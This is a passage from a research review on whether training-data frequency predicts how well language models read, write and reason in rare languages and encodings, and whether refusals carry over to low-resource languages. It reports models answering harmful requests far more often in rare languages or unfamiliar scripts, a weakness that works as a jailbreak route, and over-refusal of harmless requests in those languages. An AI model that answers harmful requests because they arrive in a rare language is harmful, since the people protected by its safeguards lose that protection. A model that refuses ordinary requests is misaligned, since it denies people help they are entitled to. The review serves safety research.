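The change in Whitespace results suggests that the original test measured more than models' unfamiliarity with the language. Sharma and Chopra had found that models often put visible characters, such as an English introduction, around their Whitespace programs, which makes the programs invalid. An agent that writes its program to a file and tests it can find and remove these characters.

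For tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code, a strategy called metaprogramming. On one early problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. Python lets the agent name each memory cell and reuse working parts, while in Brainfuck it has to keep track of every position itself.

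When the researchers banned generators but kept the other tools, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Running and testing programs therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and writing generators in a common language accounts for most of the rest. For GPT-5.4, JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python. How often a language appears in training data still matters, because the agents succeeded by turning a task in a rare language into one in a language they could use well.

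Weaker agents gained much less from tools. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% over the four languages, although it was within three percentage points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming in Python. Written advice to use generators hardly helped three weaker agents. A small library of working helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the strategy but could not write the helper code it required.

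*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar advantage in mathematics. Models that could run code used it to explore problems and test guesses as well as to calculate, and they exceeded the limits of models that reasoned only in text.

### Fading effects or harder tests

These results may mean that frequency effects are fading, and comparisons between related models support this. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decoded 54% of words across all 25 shifts, and the version with reasoning training decoded 80%. Maskey and colleagues take o4-mini's large lead over GPT-4o on Atbash as a sign that reasoning models generalise better to unfamiliar substitutions. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at least as well on Atbash without extended reasoning, so reasoning training is not the only way to close such a gap.

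The other reading is that the effects now appear on harder tasks and in the amount of computation models use. The experiments on o1-preview support this most directly, because the gaps returned when the same researchers made the same tasks harder. The Brainfuck results without generators also support it, though they don't show whether rarity or difficulty is responsible.

For a task as simple as rot-12, the first reading is right about strong models that have enough tokens or can run code. Frequency may still affect those models' performance, but their scores are often too close to 100% to tell. A better test would make the common variant hard enough that a current model fails about half the time, then compare its scores on the common and rare variants under the same token limit and without tools.

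## Forecasting which unfamiliar encodings a model can use

If frequency affects what models can do, it should help predict, before any testing, which encodings a model can use. Forecasters first have to define "use", because a model may understand an encoding well and still be unable to solve problems in it.

### Reading, writing and reasoning

Three abilities are easy to confuse:

- Reading an encoding means understanding text in it well enough to act on it, for example by answering an encoded question in plain English.
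- Writing means putting given content into the encoding correctly.
- Reasoning in an encoding means solving a problem while writing every step in it.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. GPT-4, for example, correctly decoded ordinary sentences from rot-13 more than twice as often as it correctly encoded them. A model can guess an unclear word from its context when decoding, but it has to get every letter right when encoding.

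Reasoning in an encoding is harder still, mainly because it takes so much text. A model that only has to read an encoded question of 100 tokens can then reason in English, but a model that reasons in the encoding may have to write thousands of encoded tokens. The chance of a mistake grows with length. If a model makes an average of one uncorrected mistake per thousand tokens, it handles 100 tokens without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 3,000 tokens only about 5% of the time.

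The concern about safe behaviour in other languages and codes depends mostly on how well a model can read them, since a model that understands an encoded request can answer it in English.

### What a forecast needs

At least seven things could affect whether a model can use an encoding, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Predictor | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task frequency | More examples in pretraining help all three abilities | Causal for invented tasks in small models, correlational for languages and existing ciphers |
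| Number of steps | Long solutions hurt reasoning most | Measured for shift ciphers, suggestive for languages |
| Token length | More tokens for the same text mean more chances for error | Correlational, and hard to separate from frequency |
| Model size | Larger models can use rarer encodings | Measured, with larger gains in reading than in reasoning |
| Reasoning budget | A higher token limit helps where text takes many tokens | Measured for shift ciphers, conjecture for languages |
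| Examples in the prompt | Examples help with reading more than writing | Measured, mostly small |
| Fine-tuning | A little training in an encoding improves reasoning in it | Measured, sometimes large |

How these predictors combine is conjecture. Frequency alone is not enough for a forecast, even in theory, because under the utility rule a network can learn a rare, simple task before a common, complicated one. Prabhakar and colleagues estimated the effects of several predictors together, but only for shift ciphers. Doing the same across encodings would require many encodings whose frequencies are known.

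Natural languages are the best available substitute for shift ciphers in testing these forecasts. Web text contains hundreds of languages, and counts of web pages give a rough idea of each one's share. The test is less clean than one with shift ciphers because languages also differ in grammar, script and similarity to English, so a forecast that works for languages may still fail for ciphers.

### Reasoning in less common languages

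The clearest test measures reading a language separately from reasoning in it. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) chose nine languages, three each with a high, middle and low share of mC4, a public multilingual web corpus. They fine-tuned several base models on the same 20,000 English chains of thought, then tested them on machine translations of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The models reasoned either in English or in the language of the problem. The researchers got them to reason in the problem's language by starting each response with a phrase in that language. An answer counted only if it was correct and at least 90% of the response was in the required language.

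The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Qwen solved 95% of the English problems, and Gemma solved 77%.

| Language of the problem | Share of mC4 | Qwen3, reasoning in English | Qwen3, reasoning in the language | Gemma 3, reasoning in English | Gemma 3, reasoning in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | High | 96 | 71 | 76 | 42 |
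| French | High | 94 | 89 | 78 | 55 |
| Japanese | High | 93 | 78 | 76 | 33 |
| Afrikaans | Middle | 93 | 77 | 75 | 60 |
| Thai | Middle | 92 | 77 | 74 | 34 |
| Latvian | Middle | 94 | 70 | 75 | 53 |
| Marathi | Low | 90 | 46 | 76 | 23 |
| Telugu | Low | 90 | 30 | 73 | 16 |
| Swahili | Low | 71 | 21 | 67 | 40 |

Qwen3 solved 90% of the Telugu problems when it could reason in English and 30% when it had to reason in Telugu. It could evidently read Telugu well enough for this test, so its difficulty was with reasoning in the language.

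A forecast based on frequency correctly separates the low group from the two upper groups. When Qwen3 reasoned in the language of the problem, it averaged 79% for the high group, 75% for the middle group and 32% for the low group. The forecast is much less accurate within and between the upper groups. Gemma 3 averaged 49% for the middle group and 43% for the high group, and it did better in Swahili than in Japanese. Similarity to English may explain some of this. Gemma's three best languages, Afrikaans, French and Latvian, all use the Latin alphabet, and Afrikaans is a close relative of English. But Swahili also uses the Latin alphabet, and it was Qwen3's worst language. Each language's share of mC4 may also differ from its share of the two companies' own training text.

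Some of the failures occurred because the model did not stay in the required language. On a harder set of problems from AIME, an American school contest, only 69% of Qwen3's Telugu responses met the language rule. The fine-tuning also used only English chains of thought, which probably favoured reasoning in English whatever the pretraining text contained.

Barua and colleagues measured the effect of size by comparing four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained in the same way. On the AIME problems, reading improved with size for most of the languages, and even the smallest model read Chinese and French about as well as English. The models did much worse when they had to reason in these languages. The 32-billion-parameter model reasoned no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English, and every model scored near zero in Marathi,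 Telugu and Swahili. The gaps may be narrower for the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger than these four.

The number of steps also seems to matter. On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, chains of thought were a quarter to half as long as on AIME, and the largest model did better in Chinese and French when it reasoned in those languages than when it reasoned in English. Barua and colleagues attribute the contrast with AIME to chain length, but the two tests also differ in subject and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

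Long chains can also reach the token limit. On AIME problems in Telugu, the largest model averaged 10,700 tokens when it reasoned in English and 31,100 when it reasoned in Telugu. The limit was 32,768, so most of the Telugu attempts must have come close to it. A higher limit might help some of them, but not those in which the model had begun to repeat itself. Repetition and badly formed output made up 0.7% of a 70-billion-parameter model's errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem.

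### When reading is the obstacle

Other evidence appears to contradict this, because it indicates that most of the difficulty is in reading the problem. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave reasoning models problems in ten languages and let them reason as usual, which was mostly in English. They then repeated the test with a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the chain of thought. On the easiest of three sets of mathematics problems, the translation raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 29% to 88% in Swahili and from 70% to 88% in Telugu. Across ten languages and five models, accuracy relative to each model's best language correlated at 0.95 with how well the model translated the language into English.

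The two studies agree if reading and reasoning are treated as separate abilities. Kang and colleagues never required a model to reason in Swahili or Telugu, so the main thing that could go wrong was reading. When Barua and colleagues did require models to reason in the language being tested, reasoning was the larger obstacle in every language. A forecast for a given model and language can therefore be right about one ability and badly wrong about another.

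Making a model reason in a given language usually lowers its accuracy, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found an exception when models received long documents along with the question. If the question and documents were in the same language, such as German, reasoning in that language helped. This may be because reasoning in English requires the model to translate a lot of evidence as it goes.

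### Token length and frequency

Rare languages, like rare words, usually take more tokens to encode. This makes it hard to tell whether a model does badly in a language because little of it appeared in the training data or because it takes so many tokens.

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, compared accuracy with tokens per word for ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. They fitted a separate line for each model in each of five subjects, and accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 fits. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. Lundin and colleagues say this may reflect the amount of training data as well as tokens per word. The drop in accuracy from English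 to the African languages was smaller for reasoning models. It was 34 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) separates the two predictors, but for an outcome other than accuracy. It measured how models internally represent their role as an assistant in 30 languages. A language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, still predicted this measure after the researchers adjusted for token length. It is unknown whether the same is true of accuracy, but the analysis would be easy to repeat.

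Forecasters also have to measure token length for each model. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 uses 11% more tokens than the median model for Bulgarian text and 92% more for German. German is far more common online than Bulgarian, so rarity can't explain why the gap is larger for German.

### How fine-tuning changes the forecast

A model's default behavior is a poor guide to what it can learn to do. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave Greek questions to models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. None of the 1,000 chains of thought they checked was in Greek. They then fine-tuned the models on about 118,000 examples, half of which included a chain of thought. Afterwards the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed. On a Greek test of mathematics, common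 sense and logic, the original model scored 77.2% and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5%.

In rarer languages, a little fine-tuning in the language itself can help more than much more fine-tuning in English. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 chains of thought translated into a single language and compared it with a version trained on 20,000 English ones. In Telugu, the version trained on translations scored 15% on AIME and 34% on MMLU-ProX, compared with 3% and 16% for the English-trained version. In French, it scored 2 points lower than the English-trained version on AIME and 7 points lower on MMLU-ProX, apparently because the English examples had already given the model what it could gain in French.

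In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to a forecast based on pretraining frequency. They sorted 60 languages into four tiers by number of pages in Common Crawl and tested several models that can reason in the user's language. The 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker, which was trained to reason in five languages, behaved much as frequency would predict. Its accuracy fell from 49% in the most common tier to 24% in the least common, and its chains of thought grew from 3,200 tokens to 6,600.

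The researchers' own model, with 3.35 billion parameters, trained on chains of thought in 45 languages, most of them with fewer than 5,000 examples, and on ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages. On every test, it reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time on average, including in languages for which it had seen no chains of thought. A twin model trained to reason in English was at most 3 points more accurate on five of the six tests. On the sixth, advanced mathematics, the twin scored 19% and the model that reasoned in the user's language scored 11%.

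In a smaller experiment, Mofakhami and colleagues trained models on chains of thought in one, two or ten languages besides English. When a question was in a language left out of this training, models trained on more languages were more likely to reason in that language, and they were no less accurate. A forecast based only on how common a language is in pretraining text would miss this effect. But the models' other training data covered all of these languages, so none was new to them. The experiment shows that a way of reasoning can spread between languages a model already knows, but reasoning in an encoding it had hardly seen would require more.

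### Learning an encoding from the prompt

A model might also learn an encoding from the prompt alone, in which case the encoding's frequency in training text would matter much less. Researchers have tested this with ciphers that use randomly generated keys or word lists, which no model can have memorised.

Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, trained small, 9.5-million-parameter models from scratch on only enciphered letters and their solutions. One model learned Vigenère ciphers with 32-letter keywords, in which the pattern of shifts repeats every 32 letters. Every prompt used a new keyword. After 32 solved letters, which reveal each shift once, the model decoded the rest perfectly. With fewer, it still beat two simple decoding programs on English messages but not on random letters, because it had been using English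 letter frequencies to guess the shifts it hadn't yet seen.

The same model failed when the keyword had 20 letters. With 16 letters it succeeded, but only after 32 solved letters, twice as many as the cipher requires. This would happen if the model had learned to copy the shift from exactly 32 places back, which is correct for a 16-letter keyword but not a 20-letter one, because 32 is a multiple of 16 but not of 20. When Korrapati and colleagues trained a model on keywords of 4 to 32 letters, its accuracy levelled off at about 70%, even with more than 1,500 solved letters, while a simple search program needed only 32. So these models could learn a new key from the prompt, but only for a kind of cipher they had trained on extensively.

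Large pretrained models can learn a little about a substitution they have never practised. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the tokens in familiar tests with unrelated ones. In one version the replacement was bijective, meaning that each token had one fixed replacement that no other token shared, so a reader could in principle recover the original text. In the other, each occurrence got a new random replacement, so there was no consistent mapping to learn. They only swapped tokens of similar frequency, which limits the effect of term frequency.

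The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 judged whether product reviews were positive or negative after seeing 20 examples, with 60% of the vocabulary replaced. It was right 72.3% of the time when each replaced word always had the same substitute, and 64.7% when the substitutes were random. Guessing would give 50%, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing remained when there was no cipher to learn. That part must have come from the unchanged words and other familiar features of the reviews. The gain from consistency grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 points with 50, but it was no larger for the 70-billion-parameter version. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the gain was at most 1.8 points in any of four models, although much less of the vocabulary was replaced there.

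Disguised languages allow a more realistic test. *Rashid* disguised ten languages by enciphering their letters, then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a word list, three sample translations and notes on grammar. These materials improved its translations into English but hardly helped its translations into the disguised languages, which were little better than those of a program that replaced each word using the list. A language model that graded the results gave the worst possible score to 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those into the disguised languages.

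Two other results from the same work show how much the model relied on familiar text. It answered questions in a disguised language best when it translated them into English first. Its word order in disguised Marathi was much better when it translated from Hindi, which is related to Marathi and has similar word order, than from English.

A model can also appear to learn from the prompt when it is relying on knowledge from training. In the grammar questions of *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, shuffling the translations barely affected accuracy when the languages were in their ordinary spelling, because models often recognised the language and answered from memory. Once a cipher hid the language, the models used the translations, but mostly by assigning the translations' grammar to the hidden language. When the translations were in Japanese,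 which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages with other word orders as verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations.

### What would falsify a forecast based on frequency

A reasonable forecast is that, other things being equal, a model will do better with the more common of two encodings. But a model can sometimes use an encoding that is absent from its training text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, decoded more than half of the texts in ParityShift, a newly invented cipher.

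The best test would add an invented encoding to pretraining text at several rates, keeping its token length and difficulty constant. If models read it equally well at every rate, and their scores were not all close to zero or 100%, the forecast would be wrong for reading. Researchers would have to test writing and reasoning separately. Frequency mattered for the invented tasks of Huang and colleagues, but enciphered English, unlike those tasks, shares its grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the text. Models might therefore need far fewer examples of an encoding, and frequency could matter much less.

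Fine-tuning results could also count against the forecast, for example if training a model to reason in a few common encodings made it equally good at reasoning in every encoding it could read. Pretraining frequency might then still predict which encodings the model could read, but not which ones it could reason in. The multilingual model of Mofakhami and colleagues comes closest to this result, though its accuracy varied across languages.

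With existing languages, the forecaster has to name the model, the ability and the expected ranking in advance. Gemma 3 does better in Afrikaans than in French, which counts against a ranking based on frequency alone. If the forecaster explains this result afterwards by the similarity of Afrikaans to English, and the next exception by token length, no result could refute the forecast, so the forecast has to include both factors from the start.

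Small reversals are weak evidence because scores vary with the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times on the same data, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points between two ways of training would take about 11 runs of each. A forecast that depends on gaps of this size therefore needs many more runs than most of these studies could run.

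## Whether safe behaviour carries over to less common languages and formats

A model that can read a language or an encoding may still behave less safely in it than in English. Small open models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages with little online text. But safety training in English also changes how models behave in many other languages, so comparing the languages in the training data is not enough to tell whether safe behaviour will carry over.

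### The argument

The case for concern has three premises:

1. A model's skill in a language or encoding comes mainly from pretraining, and is usually greater the more often the language or encoding appears there.
2. Alignment training covers fewer languages and encodings than pretraining does.
3. Safe behaviour does not automatically extend to everything a model understands.

If all three are true, a model understands some inputs to which its alignment training does not carry over. These inputs are the coverage gap. The idea became known in 2023 as mismatched generalization, because a model's skills and its safe behaviour extend to different ranges of input.

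The results on ciphers and number bases support the first premise, with exceptions. The second would not be a problem by itself. Even in English, alignment training covers only a tiny share of the harmful requests people could make, yet models refuse many they have never seen. If refusals extended just as easily to every language a model understands, it would hardly matter that developers train mostly in English. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

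Nearly all the systematic evidence concerns natural languages. For ciphers and other encodings, the argument relies largely on analogy.

### Where the gap should be widest

Let *U* be the probability that a model understands a request in a given language, and *F* the probability that its safe behaviour fails when it has understood. The chance that it understands a harmful request and answers it anyway is *U* × *F*. The figures in this table are invented:

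| Language | Understands (*U*) | Safe behaviour fails (*F*) | Both (*U* × *F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Safe behaviour fails most often in the rare language, but the model seldom understands requests there. In the common language, it understands nearly everything and almost always behaves safely. The risk is greatest in the moderately common language, where it is 24 times as high as in the common language and 5 times as high as in the rare one.

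How large the peak is depends on how far safe behaviour lags behind understanding. Suppose that *U* = *f*/(*f* + *a*) and *F* = *b*/(*f* + *b*), where *f* is the language's frequency in pretraining text. The model then understands half of all requests at frequency *a*, and its safe behaviour fails half the time at frequency *b*. The product is largest at *f* = √(*ab*), where it equals

1/(1 + √(*a*/*b*))².

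The peak is 83% if *b* is 100 times *a*, 25% if the two are equal, and below 1% if *b* is a hundredth of *a*. These curves are invented, like the table, but they illustrate how progress could affect the gap. Larger models can learn rarer tasks, and if the same is true of languages, *a* falls as models grow. Unless *b* falls too, the peak gets higher and moves to rarer languages. A developer could therefore widen the gap just by improving a model's knowledge of languages.

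### How many languages developers cover

Developers publish little about their alignment data, but what they publish supports the second premise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a handful with plenty of text. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages.

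Most of the 7,000 languages hardly appear online and models presumably can't understand them, so the total exaggerates the problem. It is more useful to compare the languages in a model's safety tests with those it demonstrably understands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of how the model handles single harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It also reports a test of the model's knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, with an average score of 94.0%. At least 35 of the languages in the knowledge test were therefore missing from the safety test.

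The average is too high to hide many weak results. If no language scored above 96%, the shortfalls below 96% add up to 84 points (42 × 2). Even if the three weakest languages accounted for the entire shortfall, they would still average 68% on questions where guessing gives 25%. The model seems to understand dozens of languages in which Anthropic has published no refusal rates. These scores don't show how it behaves in those languages, and Anthropic may train in more languages than it tests.

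### Refusals in common and rare languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl. Ten languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, have a share above 1%. Seven, including Arabic, Thai and Hindi, have between 0.1% and 1%. The other six, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, have below 0.1%. The models received the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language, mostly machine-translated by Google, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

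| Refusal rate, harmful / harmless requests | Above 1% | 0.1% to 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 86% / 0.9% | 74% / 2.5% | 29% / 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 95% / 1.7% | 93% / 1.6% | 70% / 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 84% / 0.6% | 70% / 1.1% | 33% / 5.9% |
| Average | 88% / 1.1% | 79% / 1.7% | 44% / 9.8% |

The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 9 points from the first group to the second, and by another 35 points from the second to the third. The pattern holds for all three models, but the size of the drop varies greatly. Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 39% for Llama and 23% for Qwen.

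Frequency predicts the order of the groups better than the order of the languages within them. Llama refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, which is in the top group, but 77% in Hebrew and 75% in Greek, which are in the middle group.

The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on who or what judges the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had already given the same three models the same harmful requests in 14 of these languages, but they translated the answers into English and used a different judge. The two studies' refusal rates in English differ by at most 6 percentage points. In Yoruba, however, Gemma refused 43% of the requests according to Wang and colleagues and 67% according to Aziz and colleagues. In both studies, refusal rates are far lower in Yoruba than in English. When Aziz and colleagues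 checked 600 answers by hand, most of the judge's mistakes were answers wrongly counted as refusals, so their figures probably somewhat overstate how safe the models are.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages that earlier tests had left out, and used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Ivanova classed languages by resources on an established scale from 0 (the least data and tools) to 5 (the most).

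| | First-language speakers | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 5% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 25% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 62% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 88% |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well safe behaviour carries over to it. Yoruba has about nine times as many speakers as Belarusian, but Qwen was much less likely to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba. Belarusian probably benefits from its closeness to Russian, which has a great deal of online text.

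Tajik is so similar to Persian that speakers of the two largely understand each other, but it uses the Cyrillic alphabet instead of the Arabic one, so it resembles a familiar language in an unfamiliar encoding. The smaller Qwen model refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger one refused only 8% in Tajik. This is only a hint that a change of script can weaken safe behaviour, because the models and judges differ and Tajik has some vocabulary of its own.

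### Larger models

Tests of larger models have generally found smaller gaps, but most also left out the rarest languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries. They gave Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 prompts in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy, crime and intellectual property. Human annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable and 74% of the other's, and no language was more than about 10 to 15% behind English.

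This gap is much narrower than the one Aziz and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. Some of the prompts in the joint test were harmless, which makes the languages look more alike. Only one of the joint test's ten languages, Swahili, is in the lowest group in Aziz and colleagues' study. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within one category of harm. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it was 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

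Claude models respond to harmful requests about equally safely in the seven languages Anthropic tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmless answers to between 99.1% (in Russian) and 99.8% (in Hindi) of harmful requests, with English at 99.4%, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest rate of harmless answers in English. But all seven languages belong to the upper two groups of Aziz and colleagues, where even 7-billion-parameter models refuse most harmful requests. There may also be a ceiling effect, as in the first tests of o1-preview.

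Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that commercial models have gaps in rarer languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 35 to 55% in West African languages, with the lowest rate in Igala. The test used only 14 requests, so each one changes a refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, reports lower rates of safe answers in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini.

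The tests are another reason for doubt. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks relevant to multilingual safety and found that they often missed linguistic variation and harms specific to a culture. Translated English requests are easy to compare across languages but may not resemble what speakers of those languages would ask. Aziz and colleagues also tried requests that people had written or edited specifically for Indonesia, in Javanese, Sundanese and other local varieties. The three models refused only 6 to 16% of them. Many of these requests concern subtler harms, such as misleading information, and they have no English version for comparison, so the low refusal rates could reflect the kind of request as much as the language.

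### Refusing harmless requests

A safety gap in rare languages can include refusing more harmless requests as well as answering more harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused about 1% of harmless requests in the most common languages and 10% in the rarest. In the most extreme case, Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones in Yoruba, so whether a request was harmful made almost no difference to how often it refused.

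The highest over-refusal rate reported in *IndicSafe* is 62%, for a Mistral model in Punjabi. Claude models also over-refuse more in some languages than in English, but at far lower rates. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.94% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Hindi and 0.21% in English, and Opus 4.6 refused 1.08% in Arabic and 0.35% in English. Anthropic found no similar difference between languages for harmful requests, so its models were slightly more cautious in some languages but not measurably safer.

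The refusal rate for harmful requests can mislead on its own, because a developer could raise it in any language by making a model refuse more of everything. Aziz and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests and call the difference selectivity. It averages 87 points in the most common languages, 77 in the middle group and 34 in the rarest. By this measure, speakers of the rarest languages get a model that is both less safe and less useful.

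### English training that changes other languages

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from training only in English. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on 24,576 pairs of English texts, each containing a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same prompt. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusted the models to make the harmless continuation more probable relative to the toxic one.

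The researchers tested the models on about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. Each model continued every prompt 25 times. The table gives the chance, averaged over the languages, that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 47% | 4% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 46% | 6% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49% | 15% |
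| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64% | 20% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 57% | 23% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of these models' parameters to save computation. The training made the models' text somewhat less fluent and, in most models, less varied. It hardly affected the larger BLOOM's knowledge and reasoning in other languages on the tests the researchers ran.

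The English training carried over to other languages because mGPT uses some of the same internal units to produce toxic text in different languages. Li and colleagues found that 36 of the model's 196,608 units respond to prompts likely to lead to toxic text and make toxic words more probable. Many of these units promote words for the same idea in several languages at once. When the researchers turned the 36 units down directly, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training similarly reduced toxicity by making these units less active, whatever the language of the prompt.

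This is good evidence that safe behaviour can extend to a language the model understands without any safety training in that language. It doesn't refute the third premise, because the software that scored toxicity supports only languages with a fair amount of text, which leaves languages like Khmer or Yoruba untested. Avoiding toxic words is also a simpler skill than refusing. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then respond differently from usual, and Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found much less transfer for refusals.

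### A shared signal for refusal

Models also appear to use a shared mechanism to refuse requests in different languages, rather than learning to refuse separately in German, Chinese and Thai. For each language, Wang and colleagues took the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction in the space of those states. The directions for different languages were nearly parallel, and changing a model's state along the direction found in one language affected refusals in the others.

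Wang and colleagues point out that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which would weaken a shared refusal signal and could explain why refusals fail more often in some languages. Ivanova's results fit this explanation. Strengthening the English signal cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen failed to refuse from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The directions she derived from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect on refusals in any language. She concludes that the signal's universality is a matter of degree.

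Aziz and colleagues place the failure at a later step. They combined the directions from the ten most common languages into one and scored each request by how far the model's state lay along it. They calculated the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% if the score held no information. It was above 85% in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. In those languages, the model therefore contained information about harm that usually did not lead to a refusal.

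Harmful requests scored lower in the rarest languages, which helps to explain why models refuse fewer of them there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Khmer, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about −1. The two groups are almost as far apart as in English, but neither reaches 5, so the model answers both.

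If this is right, a small correction for each language should restore many refusals. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that reads the model's internal state, and adjusted the classifier for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Their method strengthened the refusal signal when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed it otherwise. In the six rarest languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%.

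A third of harmful requests still got through, for reasons that varied by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these requests. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model answered even with the stronger signal. In Amharic, Qwen's worst language, the model answered more than half of all harmful requests despite the classifier flagging them. Qwen may not write Amharic well enough to produce a recognisable refusal, since writing in a language is harder than reading it.

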